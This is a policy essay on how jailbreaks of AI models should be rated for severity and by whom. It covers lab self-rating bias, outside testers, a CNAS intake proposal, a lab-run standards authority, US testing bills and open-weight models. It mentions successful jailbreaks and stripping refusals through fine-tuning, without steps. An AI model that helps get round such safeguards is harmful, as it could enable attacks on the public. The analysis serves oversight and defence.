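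The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute, has been a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The project is at an early stage, and labs can ignore it. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need a common scale far more than any single lab does, because it would have to rank reports about rival companies' models and justify the ranking to all of those companies.

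## Can governments and outside researchers rely on ratings made by the labs?

A lab that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. A high score can frighten customers, push the lab into adding safeguards that block harmless work, and give officials grounds to act. Since the export controls on Fable 5, every lab knows how far officials may go. Governments and outside researchers can use a lab's rating as a first estimate, but when someone disputes it, they have little reason to accept it until an independent assessor has repeated the tests.

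The conflict of interest can bias ratings even when everyone is honest. Raters can usually defend more than one baseline for measuring capability gain, and an engineer who spent months building a safeguard may sincerely find the arguments for a lower score more convincing. The labs also helped choose the questions in Anthropic's draft and in the Forum's framework.

Labs also have some incentives not to rate jailbreaks too low. If a lab calls a jailbreak minor and criminals then use it to rob a bank, the rating and its date are evidence of the lab's poor judgement. Labs can also rate too harshly, particularly when the model is a competitor's, so asking one lab to score another's jailbreaks would replace one conflict of interest with another.

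### Who is in the best position to score?

The best argument for letting labs rate jailbreaks themselves is that they have access outsiders lack. A lab can compare the jailbroken model with a version that never refuses, see how its classifiers scored each request, and search its logs for other people using the same technique. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only answers and refusals, and may lose the account for testing. The lab can also start rating a jailbreak within minutes of receiving a report, without sending a dangerous prompt to another organisation that might leak it. Many of the people who understand jailbreaks best work at labs, although government institutes and testing companies employ some too.

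Most of this advantage comes from things a lab could share. An auditor with the internal model and the logs would know nearly as much as the lab's staff, but would get that access only if the lab agreed or a law required it.

Outside scorers can compare companies in a way that no single lab can. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models because each developer describes its safeguards in its own terms. It also launched a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a lab would struggle to call any of them impractical.

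Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. That makes it harder for a lab to prepare a model for the test, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good.

Governments may know things that neither labs nor testing companies do. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way supporting compulsory vetting of new models, argues that safety evaluations must involve agencies with relevant classified information. For instance, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group has been looking for exactly the skill a jailbreak unlocks. That would be a good reason to raise the jailbreak's rating, but the agency might be unable to share the reason, and others would then find it hard to tell the high rating from a mistake.

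Officials have their own biases. They will be blamed if a model they cleared later helps with an attack, but few people will blame them for the useful work that a needless restriction prevented. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret.

No single party controls the scoring of software flaws. A company can publish a CVSS score for a flaw in its own product, and a public body can publish another. The US standards agency NIST has for years listed its own scores beside those of software makers in its National Vulnerability Database. The two scores sometimes differ, and readers can compare their vector strings to see which answers were different.

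A second rating is harder to get for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A security researcher can usually install the affected version of a program and repeat the attack, and the maker can't alter that copy. A lab may have changed a commercial model's classifiers before anyone checks its rating, so it would have to keep the old version available to the second scorer. Public scoring also requires staff. In 2024 the National Vulnerability Database fell far behind, leaving thousands of software flaws without a NIST score. Jailbreaks take longer to assess than software flaws because the scorer has to run experiments on several models.

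An independent auditor needn't rescore every jailbreak, though. If, hypothetically, a lab rated 200 jailbreaks in a year and scored ten of them too low, an auditor who rescored 20 at random would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and rescoring 40 would raise that to about 90%. Concentrating on jailbreaks that the lab gave a capability gain of zero would be more efficient, since under Anthropic's draft a zero alone settles the rating. The auditor would also need a complete list of the reports the lab received, because otherwise the lab could keep an awkward jailbreak out of the sample by never rating it.

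One disagreement between the lab and the auditor would prove little, because people who score software flaws often disagree with their own earlier scores. Repeated disagreements in the same direction would be more informative. If the two differed on ten ratings purely by chance, the lab's rating would be lower all ten times in only about one case in 1,000. Even this pattern would show only that one of them was consistently stricter, and someone would still have to read their reasons to decide who was right.

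### The CNAS proposal

In the CNAS analysis published on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Ben Hayum proposed that the US government set up its own process for jailbreaks. He wants CAISI and the NSA to meet AI developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

Monthly meetings seem reasonable because the advantage shifted quickly between defenders and attackers in early 2026. In January, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method, and two months later it jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

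CAISI and the NSA would also receive all new jailbreak reports. For each one, they would:

1. reproduce the jailbreak and try variants of it
2. test it on other developers' models
3. assess its severity
4. share the information across the government
5. decide what the public can safely be told

The second step would do the most to make ratings trustworthy. Had it been in place in June, someone with no product to protect would have checked Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

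Hayum suggests four axes for the severity assessment, most of which resemble the Forum's categories.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest Forum category |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many across several fields | Capability scope |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself | None |
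| Unlocks | How dangerous the results are, and whether people could already get them elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Ease of discovery, and partly ease of deployment |

The Forum should consider borrowing a separate score for depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer and then stops working is much less useful to an attacker than one that lasts for hours while the model works alone. An assessor could account for this difference in the scores for capability gain or ease of deployment, but two assessors might adjust those scores differently.

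Four days after Hayum's article, Anthropic outlined its own scale, based on similar questions. The similarity is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the labs didn't choose their categories mainly to suit themselves, but the labs' influence over the answers is a bigger worry.

Hayum's final recommendation is for the government to respond more strongly and quickly to greater risks. The mildest response is to fix the individual jailbreak. Stronger ones are to overhaul the safeguards, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. But Hayum doesn't match these responses to particular levels of severity, so a company couldn't tell from his proposal whether a given jailbreak would require a brief repair or lead to the loss of its product.

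Several later developments overlap with parts of this plan, whether or not CNAS influenced them. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, which resembles central intake but covers only one company. CAISI has also tested Fable 5's new safeguards and GLM-5.3.

In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors who can read a lab's jailbreak reports could check its ratings by rescoring a sample. But if the lab chooses the auditors, pays them and decides what they see, much of the conflict of interest will remain.

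### A standards body run by the labs

Three of the Forum's founders are also planning a separate standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

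Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without similar oversight, the new authority would be considerably weaker than FINRA. As of late September, the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

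The labs had wanted federal oversight. Li Jia's (李佳) Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Their working group had not decided whether the authority should run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to be outside the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

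For jailbreak ratings, certified auditors would be the most useful part of the plan. A lab would find it harder to skew a score in its favour if an auditor with recognised qualifications had to sign it. The authority could also require its members to report every jailbreak above a certain severity. But the companies with the most to lose from strict rules would write them, much as they wrote the Forum's framework.

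Many advocacy groups reject this arrangement. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also want compulsory, independent audits. FAR.AI, which might get more work if audits became compulsory, also signed the letter.

### Proposals for government testing

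Microsoft, which also helped found the Forum, wants a larger role for the government. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes testing by developers, by qualified third parties and, for the most advanced models, by the government before release. The company's president, Brad Smith, called for a US law requiring safety testing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that the plan would let officials halt releases of frontier models by mid-2027.

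Testing before release would not remove the need for jailbreak ratings. Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 within two days of its launch, even though outsiders had tested it extensively beforehand. Officials would therefore need to keep testing after release, or have a reliable way to assess what other people find.

Another part of Microsoft's plan, which bears more directly on ratings, separates mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. A lab could then share a severe jailbreak that nobody had misused without reporting it as a critical incident. This would make it less risky to give an honest high rating, though the protection shouldn't also let the lab delay a repair.

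In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accuses Microsoft of double standards and suspects it of trying to hold back smaller rivals. A company of Microsoft's size can bear the cost of a long government test more easily than a start-up can. That is a reason to design the tests carefully and, as Microsoft proposes, to limit them to the most capable models, but it doesn't make a lab's own ratings more reliable.

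*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy proposal, would have the government rate whole models on a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each level requires, as US agencies already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to their models, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

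Such a scale could complement jailbreak ratings. The hazard level would measure the worst a model could do without safeguards, and the jailbreak rating would measure how much of that harm a particular technique made possible. An examiner could reasonably question a lab that gave a model the highest cyber hazard level but rated every jailbreak of it as minor. The lab might be right, if its safeguards were strong and the jailbreaks produced only harmless material, but it would have to provide evidence.

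Congress is considering three bills that would write some kind of outside testing into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ over who would do the testing:

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations, and would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
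- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but with no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the government license these organisations and require every very large developer to retain one. It would also require companies to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

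Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The government could therefore have the power to stop a model before it had a dependable way to judge the jailbreak that prompted the order. Third Way recommends that any decision to block a model have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, which would reduce the damage if a rating turned out to be wrong.

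### Developers outside the Forum and models nobody can recall

None of the six companies known to have joined the Forum is Chinese, and SpaceXAI hasn't joined either. A company doesn't have to belong to the Forum to use its framework, and outsiders can rate jailbreaks of any model they can test. But the Forum has no authority over a non-member that ignores a severe rating. A US law could apply to non-members by setting conditions for selling a model in the United States, though it would do little about a model that people can download from abroad.

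Open-weight models are a harder problem wherever their developers are based, because the developer can't change or recall copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could block the technique on its own service and train its next model to resist it, but the downloaded copies would stay vulnerable.

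Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the model's refusals. For these models, the severity of any one jailbreak therefore matters less than what the model can do without safeguards. The developer has to judge those capabilities before release, since it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

Outside researchers can check ratings of open-weight models more easily than ratings of commercial ones, and without relying on the developer. They have a fixed copy that the developer can't alter, and they can measure how much a jailbreak reduces the model's ability by making a version that never refuses. However, a severe rating won't get the copies already in circulation fixed.

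A lab's rating can still serve as a warning to the people an attacker might target. Microsoft wants governments and industry to strengthen vulnerable systems in the time between a breakthrough in the most advanced models and its spread to others. Suppose a jailbreak shows that a leading commercial model can break into a common type of email server. The lab can block the jailbreak, but a downloadable model may have the same skill within months. A public agency that trusted the rating could press the server's maker to fix the weakness before then, and warn the organisations that use the server.
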